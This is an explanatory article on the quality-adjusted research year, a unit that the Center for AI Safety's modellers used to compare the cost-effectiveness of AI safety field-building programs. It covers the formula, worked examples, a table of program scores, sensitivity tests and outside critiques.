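# The quality-adjusted research year and its dollar value as a measure of AI safety programs

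## What a quality-adjusted research year is

The quality-adjusted research year (QARY) is a unit for comparing programs that try to bring people into AI safety, the study of how to keep artificial intelligence systems from causing serious harm. Evaluators use it to express what a course, prize or workshop achieves as an amount of standardized research labor, which they then compare with the program's cost.

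The quality-adjusted research year is meant to help funders split a budget among programs that produce different things. By mid-2023 the programs of the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a nonprofit, had included a summer course for undergraduates (about $330,000), a prize competition (about $65,000) and a social at a large machine-learning conference (a little over $5,000). The course produces students who may become researchers several years later. The prize gets people, most of whom already work in machine learning, to spend a short time on a chosen problem and perhaps stay interested in it. The social produces conversations. Comparing cost per participant doesn't help much. The social cost about $15 per participant and the prize about $300, but roughly anyone who stayed at the social longer than five minutes counted as a participant. Without a common measure, a funder with another $100,000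 to spend has to rely on intuition.

### Field-building and its funders

People in AI safety call this kind of work field-building, which means any activity meant to increase the number, skill or safety focus of researchers, as distinct from paying for the research itself. Coefficient Giving, a foundation formerly called Open Philanthropy, prefers "capacity-building". Its *Funding for work that builds capacity to address risks from transformative AI* lists training and mentorship programs, events, groups, and media such as podcasts and online guides. The program is unlikely to cover an academic lab's general research costs, though it might pay for a training scheme that the lab hosts. The foundation's category also includes policy, information security and public communication, while a QARY counts only research.

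Many organizations now do this work. BlueDot teaches online courses, MATS runs in-person research programs in Berkeley, and ML4Good holds bootcamps in several parts of the world. Kairos, which started in mid-2024, supports university groups and runs workshops and SPAR, by its own account the largest research training program in the field. Kairos had three staff in January 2026 and aimed for programs that could add participants at little extra cost. CAIS conducts research and also builds the field through safety competitions, workshops and fellowships, according to a hiring notice that oliver z posted on its behalf.

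The money comes from a few funders. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) ranks Coefficient Giving as by far the largest funder of AI safety, followed by the OpenAI Foundation and Longview Philanthropy, by expected giving in 2026, though many of its figures are best guesses. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* reports that the foundation committed $168 million to technical safety, security and field-building in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and is on track to commit over $1 billion in 2026. Courses and workshops account for only part of these totals, which include very large research grants, such as $160 million to one new alignment organization. Still, there is much more money to allocate than there was when the QARY appeared.

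### Where the unit came from

CAIS commissioned cost-effectiveness models to help it decide which field-building programs to run, at what scale, and how to divide money among them. The modellers published an introduction to the quality-adjusted research year and two analyses, one of programs for students and one of programs for people already working in machine learning. The stated purpose of the second, *Cost-effectiveness of professional field-building programs for AI safety research* (July 11, 2023), is to support strategic decisions without determining them, and a program with a low score may still deserve a place in a portfolio.

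CAIS staff supplied many of the judgments that go into the models, alongside people who had run such programs. CAIS's director, Dan Hendrycks, gave high-level guidance early on and later made a few sanity checks. But the numbers are not an official CAIS ranking. The modellers warned that CAIS did not necessarily endorse them in full, and described most of their assumptions as first-pass guesses. The results are probably best read as showing what follows from roughly the CAIS view of AI safety in mid-2023, plus a good deal of quick estimation.

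### The seven conditions

One QARY is a year of research that meets seven conditions. Few real years meet all seven, so each condition has an adjustment for work that falls short of it or exceeds it.

1. The labor comes to 2,000 hours, or 40 hours a week for 50 weeks. Someone who spends half of that time on research supplies half a year.
2. A research scientist does the work. An hour from a professor, an engineer or a PhD student counts for more or less than a scientist's hour.
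3. The researcher has average ability. The comparison group is the whole machine-learning research community, not the much smaller group that works on safety.
4. The topic is as relevant to safety as adversarial robustness, which is the study of how to make AI models withstand inputs that someone has designed to fool them.
5. The researcher works at peak productivity. Years early in a career, before the person has reached that peak, count for less.
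6. All of the research happens in the present. Work that comes later counts for less, and the CAIS models take off 20% for each year of delay.
7. The researcher stays in the AI profession. For a future year, the evaluator multiplies by the probability that the person has not left by then.

Hours, productivity over a career and the chance of leaving the profession are matters of fact, even if they are hard to forecast. The other inputs are judgments, such as how many hours of an engineer's time equal an hour of a professor's, or how much a year's delay reduces the worth of a result.

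Adversarial robustness is only a reference point. Its relevance is 1 by definition, and evaluators rate every other topic against it. An evaluator who thinks adversarial robustness matters little can still use the unit, but will give most other safety topics high relevance scores.

### Three exchange rates

Three of the adjustments are exchange rates. For each one, the evaluator asks how many hours of one kind of labor are worth giving up for an hour of another kind, all else equal.

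Scientist-equivalence converts the time of different types of researchers into research scientist time. In the CAIS models, a professor has a scientist-equivalence of 10, so one hour of a professor's time counts as ten hours of a research scientist's. Engineers and PhD students both have a scientist-equivalence of 0.1.

Ability is the value of an hour of a researcher's work relative to an hour from a researcher of average ability in machine learning. The modellers put the PhD students in a strong university safety group at about 1.5, so two hours from one of them are worth three from an average PhD student.

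Relevance sets how much research on one topic counts compared with research on another. CAIS rates research on trojans (hidden triggers that make a model misbehave when they appear in its input) at 10, so an hour on trojans counts as much as ten hours on adversarial robustness. Some topics have a relevance of 0, so work on them adds no QARYs.

The evaluator scores a year of someone's work by multiplying all the factors together, and scores a career by adding up the years, which the CAIS model does with an integral. Because the factors multiply, scores can differ widely between people. A professor of average ability who works full-time on trojans this year, at peak productivity, produces 10 × 1 × 10, or 100 QARYs. A PhD student of average ability who spends the same year on adversarial robustness, also at peak productivity, produces 0.1 QARYs, a thousandth as much for the same 2,000 hours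 of work.

Multiplying the rates in this way also assumes that they don't depend on one another. For the product to be correct, a professor must be worth ten scientists on every topic, and a researcher's ability must carry over in full from adversarial robustness to trojans. Holding everything else the same makes each rate clear to an evaluator who considers it alone, but the product of three such rates may not match the value the same evaluator would give when judging all three together.

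### What would have happened anyway

A program's score is its counterfactual effect, which is the number of QARYs expected with the program minus the number expected without it. This differs from the total research that its participants go on to do.

Suppose a student takes an AI safety course in her second year of university. She had already settled on a PhD in adversarial robustness and would produce 5 QARYs over her career without the course. Unless the course makes her a better researcher or gets her started sooner, it is credited with none of those QARYs, even though she may be its most successful graduate. A classmate was heading for a research career on a topic with zero relevance to AI safety. If the course turns him toward adversarial robustness and he also produces 5 QARYs, it is credited with all 5. Most students will fall between these two cases. If the course raises a third student's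 chance of such a career from 20% to 30%, the expected gain is 10% of 5 QARYs, or half a QARY.

A list of impressive alumni is weak evidence for a program, because a course that admits only committed students will have many graduates in the field even if it changed very little. Nobody can observe what would have happened without the program. In the CAIS models, the figures for that scenario come largely from estimates by people who had run similar programs.

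### The comparison with health

The name resembles that of a much older unit, the quality-adjusted life year (QALY), which health economists use to compare treatments. One QALY is one year in full health. As DIA Global Forum's *NICE Methods Changes* explains, the unit combines length of life with a score for quality of life on a scale from 0 to 1, so two years at a quality of 0.5 also make one QALY. Both the QALY and the QARY multiply time by a quality weight, but their weights have very different origins.

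In Britain, patients describe their health on a short questionnaire, the EQ-5D-5L, which covers mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain, and anxiety or depression. Members of the general public, rather than the patients, judge how good or bad the different states would be, according to *The EQ-5D-5L* by NICE, the body that assesses whether treatments offer the health service value for money. For the newest set of weights, Donna Rowen and colleagues asked 1,200 representative UK adults how many years of life each would trade to avoid impaired health (*A United Kingdom Value Set for the EQ-5D-5L*). Someone who sees no difference between ten years in some state and seven years in full health in effect gives that state a weight of 0.7. NICE has used the new weights since August 27, 2026, according to *EQ-5D population norms for England* (Cheng, Li and Thakumar, 2026).

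The QARY is not based on such a survey. To estimate relevance, the modellers asked practitioners which topics participants would work on, then multiplied the answers by CAIS's judgment of what each topic is worth. A QARY figure therefore means little without knowing whose judgments it uses. A funder that rated trojans at 1 instead of 10 would count the professor's work as 10 QARYs instead of 100.

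QALY estimates also depend on which survey weights are used, and Cheng and colleagues note that no external gold standard can settle which of the competing British sets is most accurate. ISPOR's *How Is Health Valued in the United Kingdom?* (2026) describes a reanalysis of 39 past NICE decisions with the new weights. The QALYs gained from cancer drugs rose by 12.5% on average, while those from non-cancer treatments that improve life without extending it fell by 37.5%. Shifts of that size can change whether a treatment looks worth its price. But they are much smaller than the tenfold change in the trojans example, and the CAIS modellers accept that reasonable people might differ over relevance by orders of magnitude.

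The scales also differ at the top. A health weight cannot exceed 1, because nothing on the scale is better than full health, so a person can gain at most one QALY from a year of life. The weights in a QARY have no upper limit. One QARY is therefore usually far less than a year of a good safety researcher's work, although the name suggests the two are equal. For comparison with field-building, the modellers imagined paying a talented scientist, with ten times average ability, to work on trojans for a year. Ability and relevance alone bring that year to 100 QARYs, but the model's figure is 84, presumably because of the allowances for time, productivity and leaving the field. By that standard, a program that produces 42 QARYs does about as much as that scientist would in six months.

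To decide what to pay for QARYs, a funder needs to know their value as well as their number. Value per QARY is the most a funder should pay for one more. The CAIS models offer no figure for this comparable to the £25,000 to £35,000 per QALY that NICE (2026) applies to medicines. They do estimate cost per QARY, which is the dollars a program spends divided by the QARYs it produces, but they report the inverse, QARYs per million dollars.

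## How the Center for AI Safety's model scores a program

A program's score is its counterfactual effect in QARYs divided by its cost. To find the effect, the modellers put each participant's career through one formula twice, with the program and without it, and take the difference. They set out the formula in the Center for AI Safety's *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research*:

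$$\text{QARYs per participant} = s \times a \times \int_0^{60} h(t)\, r(t)\, p(t)\, d(t)\, k(t)\, dt$$

The two factors in front of the integral are scientist-equivalence (*s*) and ability (*a*). Inside the integral, *t* is the number of years since the program began, and the other factors are labor (*h*), relevance (*r*), productivity (*p*), the discount for delay (*d*) and the probability of staying in AI (*k*). The discount is 0.8 to the power *t*, so a research year that starts eight years after the program begins counts about a sixth as much as one that starts when it begins.

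Scientist-equivalence and ability are outside the integral because the modellers treat them as constant over a career. This is a simplification for scientist-equivalence, because a PhD student counts as 0.1 of a scientist but may later become a scientist, a professor or an engineer. The modellers put the average value of those outcomes at about 0.67, so a student's career needs two integrals, one for the years before the PhD ends and one for the years after.

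The modellers evaluate each program as if it had not yet happened, even those CAIS had already run. Costs and participant numbers are therefore uncertain in the model, and the published scores are expected values.

### A worked example

The modellers introduce the formula with an invented program that costs $200,000 and takes ten undergraduates. Each student graduates two years from now and does research until retirement, 60 years from now, which makes 58 years of work. Each has a 2% chance of becoming a research scientist, so *s* is 0.02. Ability is average and the topic is adversarial robustness, so *a* and *r* are both 1. For the moment, the modellers take nothing off for low productivity, delay or leaving the field. One student then produces

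0.02 × 1 × 58 = 1.16 QARYs.

Without the program, the same student would work on a topic with a relevance of 0 and so produce no QARYs. With ten students, the program therefore adds 11.6 QARYs. It costs $200,000, which works out to 58 QARYs per $1 million, or a little over $17,000 per QARY.

A second hypothetical program, for people already in the profession, costs $100,000 and reaches 100 machine-learning researchers. Each counts as one scientist and has 60 years of work ahead. The program gives each researcher a 1% chance of working on adversarial robustness instead of an irrelevant topic. That comes to 0.6 QARYs per person, 60 in all, or 600 per $1 million spent.

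### From the examples to real programs

The modellers then replace the invented inputs with their estimates for real programs, a few at a time. Two programs show how this changes the score. Undergraduate Stipends is a $50,000 program that pays undergraduates who have found research opportunities in machine-learning safety. The NeurIPS Social is the $5,200 gathering at a large machine-learning conference.

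| Inputs added at each stage | Stipends: QARYs | Stipends: QARYs per $1M | Social: QARYs | Social: QARYs per $1M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost and number of participants | 28 | 560 | 180 | 34,000 |
| Career prospects and scientist-equivalence | 130 | 2,600 | 400 | 77,000 |
| Ability and relevance | 900 | 18,000 | 2,100 | 394,000 |
| Productivity, staying in AI and delay | 17 | 340 | 150 | 29,000 |

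The first stage changes only the budget and the number of participants. At 1.16 QARYs per student, 28 QARYs imply about 24 students, at roughly $2,000 each. A student cost $20,000 in the worked example, so the score rises about tenfold, from 58 to 560. The Social's score is based on the example for professionals, where a participant cost $1,000. The Social's 180 QARYs imply about 300 people at less than $20 each, and the score rises from 600 to 34,000.

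At the second stage, the modellers replace the flat 2% chance of becoming a scientist with estimates of a student's chances of pursuing safety research seriously (for example by getting a relevant internship), entering a top PhD program, and finding a post at a well-known research institution, with or without the PhD. They multiply the chance of each path by the scientist-equivalence of the job it leads to. For Undergraduate Stipends, the result is more than four times as high as before, with each student counting as about 0.09 of a scientist instead of 0.02. Professorships can account for much of such a figure, because a 1% chance of becoming a professor adds as much as a 10% chance of becoming a scientist.

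The Social's score also rises at this stage because many attendees are professors, so the average participant counts as a little over two scientists. The same adjustment lowers the score of the Trojan Detection Challenge, the prize competition, from 1,800 to 690 per $1 million because many of its entrants are engineers.

Relevance accounts for most of the change in the score at the third stage. The students on stipends have about average ability, so almost all of the sevenfold rise comes from what they work on. The estimate implies that the stipend adds about 7 to the average relevance of their future research, compared with 1 in the worked example. For the Social, *Cost-effectiveness of professional field-building programs for AI safety research* uses a much smaller change of about 0.05. That still multiplies the score by five, because the example for professionals assumed only 0.01.

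A change of 0.05 would result if one person in 200 moved from an irrelevant topic to trojans for the rest of their career. About 300 people attend the Social, so its score depends on one or two such moves, or on many smaller ones that add up to the same amount. Practitioners estimated these changes of topic, and being wrong about a single person who switches would alter the result a good deal.

The last stage removes most of what the earlier stages added. Undergraduate Stipends falls from 18,000 to 340, a factor of about 50, and the Social falls from 394,000 to 29,000, a factor of about 14. Most of the drop comes from the discount for delay. In the first worked example, 58 years of work that start two years from now shrink to 2.9 years when each year of delay takes off 20%. Undergraduate Stipends loses an even larger share, presumably because students count as more than a tenth of a scientist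 only after a PhD, and because they start out below their peak productivity.

For someone who is already working, the discount reduces 60 years of steady research to about 4.5, a factor of 13. This accounts for almost all of the Social's loss, so low productivity and departures from the field seem to add little. The discount also makes the 60-year horizon less important, because research more than 20 years away makes up only about 1% of the discounted total.

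Undergraduate Stipends make a large change to a few careers that mostly lie in the future, while the Social makes an immediate but tiny change to many careers, a good number of them senior. The stipends come to roughly 24 students × 0.09 of a scientist each × 7 of added relevance × 1.1 discounted years, or 17 QARYs. The Social comes to roughly 300 people × 2.2 scientists each × 0.05 of added relevance × 4.3 discounted years, or a little over 140 QARYs, close to the published 150. These factors come from dividing one published stage by the one before, so the match is not an independent check on the model.

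### The results

The table lists all the programs in order of score. The first three columns of numbers come from the modellers, and the last is the cost per QARY, calculated from their rounded figures.

| Program | Cost | QARYs | QARYs per $1M | Cost per QARY |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atlas Fellowship | $9,000,000 | 43 | 4.7 | $209,000 |
| MLSS course | $330,000 | 6.4 | 19 | $52,000 |
| Baseline: PhD student on trojans, 5 years | $250,000 | 8.7 | 35 | $29,000 |
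| Student Group | $350,000 | 50 | 140 | $7,000 |
| Baseline: scientist on trojans, 1 year | $500,000 | 84 | 170 | $6,000 |
| Undergraduate Stipends | $50,000 | 17 | 340 | $2,900 |
| Trojan Detection Challenge | $65,000 | 26 | 390 | $2,500 |
| NeurIPS Workshop | $110,000 | 360 | 3,300 | $310 |
| Hypothetical: cheaper workshop | $35,000 | 250 | 7,000 | $140 |
| Hypothetical: power aversion prize | $50,000 | 490 | 9,900 | $100 |
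| NeurIPS Social | $5,200 | 150 | 29,000 | $35 |

The top score is about 6,000 times the bottom one. Much of that range comes from differences in cost per participant. The Atlas Fellowship was a ten-day program for high school students that came with a scholarship, and its first-stage figures imply a cost of around $80,000 per student. Its participants were also the youngest, so the adjustments for productivity, delay and leaving the field cut its score by a factor of about 70, the largest cut of any program.

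The inputs for Atlas are also the weakest. Its organizers were too busy to discuss them, so the modellers guessed, and they say they leaned toward optimism where they were deeply unsure. Atlas was mainly a rationality program with some AI safety content, and the score leaves out anything it did for other purposes.

MLSS, the summer course for undergraduates, cost far less per student than Atlas, but in the model it changed the relevance of students' later research only slightly. CAIS had already replaced it with another course, Intro to ML Safety, which the modellers expected to do better.

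The Student Group is a composite of existing groups at top universities. It scores fairly well because it reaches many people for its budget and some of them are already PhD students. Those students start producing research soon, and the last-stage adjustments reduce the group's score by a factor of only about 20.

The two hypothetical programs are variations on real ones. The cheaper workshop is the NeurIPS Workshop with $75,000 less in awards. It keeps 250 of the original 360 QARYs, though that figure depends on the modellers' rough assumptions about how funding affects attendance and entries. The power aversion prize is the Trojan Detection Challenge with $15,000 less in awards and a new topic, AI systems that avoid seeking power. CAIS rates that topic at 100, ten times as high as trojans. As with the original prize, 2% of entrants' later research moves to the competition's topic, but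 the move is now worth ten times as much. The gap between the two prizes, 26 and 490 QARYs, therefore comes mainly from CAIS's choice of rating.

### Why one scientist counts as 84 research years

The two baselines represent direct funding of researchers. The talented scientist's year on trojans costs $500,000, and $250,000 pays for a talented PhD student to spend five years on the same topic. Without the money, both would work on something with no relevance to safety. (In the introductory post, the Center for AI Safety describes the topic as anomaly detection, which may be a slip or an earlier label.)

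One reader of the student analysis asked in the comments how a single scientist could supply more than 80 years of research, and guessed that the model might include side effects such as mentoring, which it doesn't. Replies on behalf of the project explained how the 100 that comes from relevance and ability (10 × 10) shrinks to 84. The scientist's work is spread over the coming year, so it arrives about six months late on average, and the 20% discount reduces the 100 to a little under 90. The rest of the reduction comes from productivity slightly below its peak, which must take off about another 6%.

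The PhD student also begins with 100, but other factors pull the total down. In the same thread, one of the modellers offered a rough calculation:

100 × 0.5 (productivity) × 0.1 (scientist-equivalence) × 5 (years) × 0.5 (discount) = 12.5.

The modeller added that correcting the errors in these rough numbers would give 8.4; the published figure is 8.7. But correcting the discount raises the estimate to 15 instead of lowering it, because a 20% discount averages about 0.6 over five years, not 0.5. To bring the estimate down to 8.7, the student's output over the whole PhD would have to average about 0.3 of a full year at peak productivity. That is possible if the early years are much less productive than the middle ones, or if the student spends part of the time on something other than research, but the replies don't go into that much detail.

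The modellers also lower both baselines by assuming that their benefits stop when the funding ends, whereas they credit the field-building programs with changes that last through participants' careers. If the scientist kept working on trojans for good after the funded year, the discounted years of work would rise up to fivefold, and the score would go from 170 to as much as 840 per $1 million. That would put direct funding well ahead of Undergraduate Stipends and the Trojan Detection Challenge. On the other hand, the modellers assume that the money is certain to move the scientist from a worthless topic to a good one, but a talented person who wants to work on trojans might well have done some safety research anyway.

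### The missing tenfold ability

The factor of 10 for ability appears only in the baselines. In the professional programs, every participant has an ability of 1. Student averages range from about 0.9 for MLSS to 1.1 for Atlas, and only the PhD students in the Student Group have a higher figure. So when the modellers compare field-building with direct funding, they compare people of roughly average ability with people who have ten times that ability. They acknowledge this and liken the assumption to a funder who reliably picks unusually productive researchers.

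The factor of 10 is a strong assumption by the modellers' own standards. In a footnote on student ability, the Center for AI Safety says that researchers may turn out to differ by several orders of magnitude once their publications are known, but warns against being nearly that confident beforehand. The PhD baseline uses the same factor as the one for established scientists, even though someone about to start a PhD usually has very little publication record for a funder to read.

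Another reader then went through the public code and could not find the factor. Every ability parameter in the files was 1, and so was the average ability in each of the models when the reader had the code print it. The reader asked where the 10 came from and got no reply in the thread. A separate question there, about how the modellers had arrived at the ability figures for students, also got no reply.

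The introductory file in the Center for AI Safety's repository, *AI safety cost-effectiveness*, doesn't settle the matter either. It lists the seven real programs that the code covers and explains what each folder does, but it doesn't mention ability or list the baselines. One folder holds the scripts that generated material for the published posts, so the 10 may come from those scripts instead of the parameter files. The public files may also differ from the ones the modellers used in 2023.

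The published table must have used the higher figure somewhere, though. A scientist who works for one year on a topic with a relevance of 10 can produce at most 10 QARYs if ability is 1, and the table lists 84. It is therefore unclear whether someone who runs the public code would get the published results. If the reader is right about the files, they also lack the student averages of 0.9, 1.1 and 1.5, though those would change the results much less.

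The baseline scores fall sharply if the researchers are assumed to be average. With an ability of 1, the scientist produces 8.4 QARYs, and the score drops from 170 to about 17 per $1 million, slightly below MLSS at 19. The PhD baseline drops from 35 to 3.5, below Atlas. The modellers conclude that Atlas and MLSS lag behind direct funding, but with average researchers in the baselines, MLSS beats both baselines and Atlas beats the PhD one.

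An ability of 1 is probably too low for this purpose. A funder with $500,000 to spend on one person would look for someone well above average, and could probably find one. But the posts offer no evidence for 10 in particular, so it helps to ask how good the scientist would have to be to match each program:

- 1.1 times average ability to match MLSS
- about 8 times to match the Student Group
- about 20 times to match Undergraduate Stipends
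- about 23 times to match the Trojan Detection Challenge
- nearly 200 times to match the NeurIPS Workshop
- about 1,700 times to match the Social

Either the scientist or the Student Group could easily score higher, since a funder may reasonably be unsure whether the scientist is six or ten times as good as average. The workshop and the Social stay far ahead of the scientist at any plausible level of ability. A funder who doubts those two results would do better to check the relevance estimates.

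### Tests on the less contested inputs

The modellers also checked how far the scores move when some of the more ordinary inputs change. For student programs they ran four tests, each in both directions:

- They widened or narrowed the gap in scientist-equivalence between scientists and other researchers by a factor of about 3.2 (half an order of magnitude).
- They changed the fixed hours of staff time by a factor of about 1.8, and wages by about 1.3.
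- They changed fixed costs other than labor by a factor of about 3.2.
- They changed graduates' chances of getting a job as a scientist, professor or engineer at a strong institution by a factor of about 1.3.

The Center for AI Safety calls the results "surprisingly stable". Only one change moved any student program's cost-effectiveness by half an order of magnitude or more: changing scientist-equivalence for the Student Group. This is probably because the group includes current PhD students, whose work gains or loses value when scientist-equivalence changes.

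The stability is less surprising given how small the changes were. Most of the inputs multiply one another, so raising job prospects by a third should raise a program's score by about a third. Only an unusual program's score would triple. A test on job prospects would be more informative if it used the range of values that informed people actually believe, which for high school students could be much wider than a third either way. The tests also leave out ability. The modellers treated relevance separately and found that plausible disagreements about it could change the results by a factor of a thousand.

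A change of half an order of magnitude, which the modellers count as small, could also reorder parts of the table. The Student Group (140), the scientist baseline (170), Undergraduate Stipends (340) and the Trojan Detection Challenge (390) are within a factor of three of one another, so small changes could put them in almost any order. No change of that size could raise Atlas to the level of the workshop.

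For the professional programs, the tests again varied scientist-equivalence and labor costs. They also varied how many researchers work on each entry, how many hours they spend on it, and how senior the entrants and attendees are, each by a factor of about 1.8. The modellers describe the results for the prize and the workshop as "somewhat stable" and those for the Social as less stable.

The Social's score depends heavily on its cost estimate because its budget is only $5,200. About $2,700 of that covers fixed costs, which stay the same however many people come, and the modellers hold the total budget constant in these tests. If staff need 1.8 times as many hours and earn 1.3 times as much, labor costs more than double. If the fixed costs were mostly labor, they would rise above $6,000, leaving no money to admit anyone. A real organizer would need about $9,000 to hold the same event, including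 the roughly $2,600 that pays for the attendees. With the same 150 QARYs, the Social would then score about 17,000 per $1 million rather than 29,000, still the highest figure in the table. Someone who forgot to count 50 hours of staff time at $100 an hour would have reported almost twice the correct score.

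## The case for a single unit

Funders of AI safety work constantly compare unlike programs, mostly without writing the comparison down. *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, by a member of Coefficient Giving's capacity-building team, gives an example. The author joined in 2021 and at first split their time evenly between grants for technical research and capacity-building. They later moved to capacity-building full-time, partly because that team seemed several times more impactful, "maybe an order of magnitude", though technical grants now look considerably better to them than they did in 2021. "Several times" is an exchange rate between two kinds of grants, but it has no stated unit, so a colleague who thinks the right figure is two, or a half, has little basis for disputing it.

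Defenders of a common unit point out that any split of a budget implies rates like this one. A funder who pays $50,000 for a prize and turns down a $50,000 course has in effect decided that the prize does at least as much good. Over many such decisions, the implied rates can contradict one another. The funder may pay ten times as much for a new researcher through one program as through another without noticing, because one program reports its graduates and the other its attendees. Scoring every program in a single unit rules out such contradictions. Seven programs need only seven scores, whereas comparing them in pairs takes 21 judgments, which may not be consistent with one another.

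Suppose a funder accepted the CAIS figures and paid for both MLSS and Undergraduate Stipends. Moving $50,000 from the course to a second round of stipends would lose about 1 QARY and gain about 17. The funder might still have good reasons to keep the money in the course, since a second round might attract weaker applicants, or the course might do something that a QARY doesn't count. But each of these is a specific claim that others can check or dispute. The modellers hoped that organizations that disagreed could see which assumption divided them and how much it mattered.

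At least once, an outside reader has used the code to question an estimate. The reader saw that the NeurIPS Social was estimated to raise the average relevance of attendees' research from 0.206 to 0.2574, an increase of 25%, and thought this was a lot for a social. The increase seemed to come from a line that assumed a gain of 0.2 for each of 103 people, and the reader asked where the 103 came from. The code also divided the total gain by 400 attendees, although the model expected only about 312. If 312 is right, the average gain should be about 0.066 instead of 0.051, and the Social's score should rise by more than a quarter. Nobody could have found either problem in a statement that socials are good value. The code gives no evidence for the 103, though, and writing the assumption down makes it easier to check but no more accurate.

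The argument from budgets shows that a funder has exchange rates, but not that CAIS has the right ones or that research is the right thing to count. The modellers suggest that a funder with other goals could set a fixed rate between QARYs and those other goods. This would keep the budget consistent without counting everything as research.

### Three advantages over estimating risk

The obvious alternative is to estimate how much a program reduces the probability of human extinction or a similarly permanent disaster, since that reduction is what funders of AI safety ultimately want. People often express it in basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) of existential risk. The modellers claim that QARYs improve on such estimates by allowing comparison across programs, breaking down into parts that are easier to measure, and giving feedback sooner.

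The first claim needs some qualification, because basis points of risk would also allow comparison across programs, as the modellers concede, and would cover lobbying and security work, which QARYs leave out. The advantage of QARYs is that the comparison requires fewer assumptions. A funder can rank two programs by risk reduction without knowing how much risk one QARY removes, as long as the amount is the same for both. Nobody knows that amount to within a factor of a thousand, but it cancels out, so a program that produces twice as many QARYs per dollar removes twice as much risk per dollar.

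The cancellation works only if every QARY is worth the same, wherever it comes from and however many came before it. It fails if a topic needs some minimum number of researchers before it makes progress, or if the students from one program need the mentors from another. The modellers list such threshold effects and interactions as things their models ignore. The unit also still requires some judgment about risk, because evaluators who don't have to estimate the absolute size of an effect must still estimate ratios between effects. When CAIS rates an hour on power aversion at 100 and an hour on adversarial robustness at 1, it presumably means roughly that the first does a hundred times as much to prevent a disaster.

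The second advantage, that the parts are measurable, depends on someone measuring them. The number of people who entered a competition, what they published before and after, and which jobs they took are much easier to find out than how far the competition reduced the risk of extinction. But the modellers mostly asked practitioners for their beliefs, so the published scores contain few measurements of the part that matters most. *Cost-effectiveness of professional field-building programs for AI safety research* calls asking practitioners "not a robust method" for estimating relevance and recommends comparing participants' research records with those of a control group.

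Early signs give faster feedback only if they predict the later ones and are large enough to see. Cost and attendance are known within weeks, and the modellers designed the cost model so that it can also evaluate a program after the fact. Changes in research topic are harder to detect. The Trojan Detection Challenge had a little over 200 entrants and cost about $300 per participant. The model assumes that 2% of the entrants' later research moves to trojans, except for engineers, who are assumed not to change topic. That amounts to four people at most. An organizer who checked publications two years later might find two switches or six, and either would be compatible with the estimate. Pooling several competitions would help, and would still give an answer decades before any evidence about extinction.

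### What the power aversion prize teaches

The hypothetical prize on power aversion is the clearest case of the model informing a design. It scores 490 QARYs, compared with 26 for the Trojan Detection Challenge, and costs slightly less. The modellers conclude that prizes should focus on the most important topics, and say that moving from a topic rated 10 to one rated 100 brings ten times the benefit. But their table shows nineteen times the benefit, or 25 times per dollar.

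The difference probably comes from what the entrants would have worked on otherwise. For the original prize, the modellers assumed that half of the research by scientists, professors and PhD students was already on trojans, with a relevance of 10, and half on topics with a relevance of 0.1. The average is 5.05. Moving 2% of that research to trojans therefore raises average relevance by

0.02 × (10 − 5.05) = 0.099.

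If the same people move 2% of their research to power aversion instead, the gain is

0.02 × (100 − 5.05) = 1.9.

The second gain is about 19 times the first, which matches the table. Subtracting 5 from 10 halves the benefit, while subtracting 5 from 100 hardly changes it. A tenfold gain would be right if half of the new prize's entrants were already working on power aversion, because that would halve the benefit in both cases. This calculation is a reconstruction, since the modellers don't set it out. The new prize should also attract slightly fewer entrants with the smaller award.

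By the same arithmetic, a funder who rated power aversion at 20 instead of 100 would expect about three times the benefit of the original prize, or a little under 80 QARYs. At a rating of 5, switching the entrants to power aversion would add nothing, because their existing research is already worth that much on average. The hypothetical prize also assumes that a competition on power aversion would be as easy to design and as attractive to enter as one on trojans, and a real organizer would have to test this.

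Under the formula, a prize can also gain more by attracting researchers from less relevant areas, however CAIS rates power aversion. If none of the entrants to the original prize had already worked on trojans, and all of their research had a relevance of 0.1, the gain would have been 0.02 × 9.9, or about 0.2. That is twice the original figure for the same topic and the same money. An organizer could therefore advertise to researchers in other areas instead of to those already in the field. Someone who looked only at the number and quality of the entries might do the opposite, since people who already work on trojans probably submit the best ones.

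### A conversion from AI Safety Camp

The unit's main promise is that separate organizations can compare results. AI Safety Camp is a small test case. It is an online, part-time program in which newcomers work in teams on projects, each under a research lead. One edition had 130 participants on 26 projects. When the camp was short of money, its organizers commissioned an assessment from Arb Research, a consultancy, and reported as a preliminary result that the camp produced new AI safety researchers for roughly $12,000 to $30,000 each.

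Sam Holton, the main evaluator, put most trust in the tracking data for participants in the fourth to sixth camps, which were online and had a consistent format. Earlier camps met in person, when fewer people had heard of AI safety, so they probably attracted people already committed to it. He and his colleagues treated an effect as negligible if they couldn't model or measure it well. This made the estimate more conservative, but it left out any benefit to the research leads, and one commenter thought the field most lacked people able to lead projects.

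The evidence came largely from participants. In the comments on *This might be the last AI Safety Camp*, a former participant who had also donated to the camp said that most of the assessment seemed to consist of asking alumni what they thought of the camp and what they were doing now. He added that the records had missed a grant his team won after the camp until he pointed it out. In response to worries about independence, one organizer said that Holton had no ties to the camp, although a colleague of his at Arb had taken part in early editions, and suggested reading the report with some skepticism. Another organizer acknowledged that it is hard to tell whether the most successful alumni would have succeeded without the camp, and had asked Arb to put that question to those alumni directly.

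When a commenter drew Holton's attention to the CAIS models, he tried a conversion. He assumed that each new researcher would do ten years of quality-adjusted, time-discounted work, and took the top of the cost range:

10 QARYs ÷ $30,000 = 333 QARYs per $1 million.

He thought this was similar to the CAIS estimate for MLSS and concluded that the two approaches gave comparable results. But the final score for MLSS is 19, so his figure was about 17 times as high. He said he hadn't read the CAIS work in full, and he may have mistaken another number for the MLSS score. The score for Undergraduate Stipends is 340 per $1 million, and 340 is also the number of QARYs that MLSS produces before the adjustments for productivity, delay and leaving the field.

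A reply gave two reasons why 333 was much too high. The figure did not account for the low weight that CAIS gives to engineers. Also, with a 20% discount, even an endless career is worth only about five years of present work, so it could not be worth ten. Holton accepted both points. He assumed that half of the new researchers would become scientists, ignored the rest, and cut the ten years to 4.5, which lowered the estimate to about 75 per $1 million. He noted that a three-year delay before people entered the field would reduce it to a little under 40.

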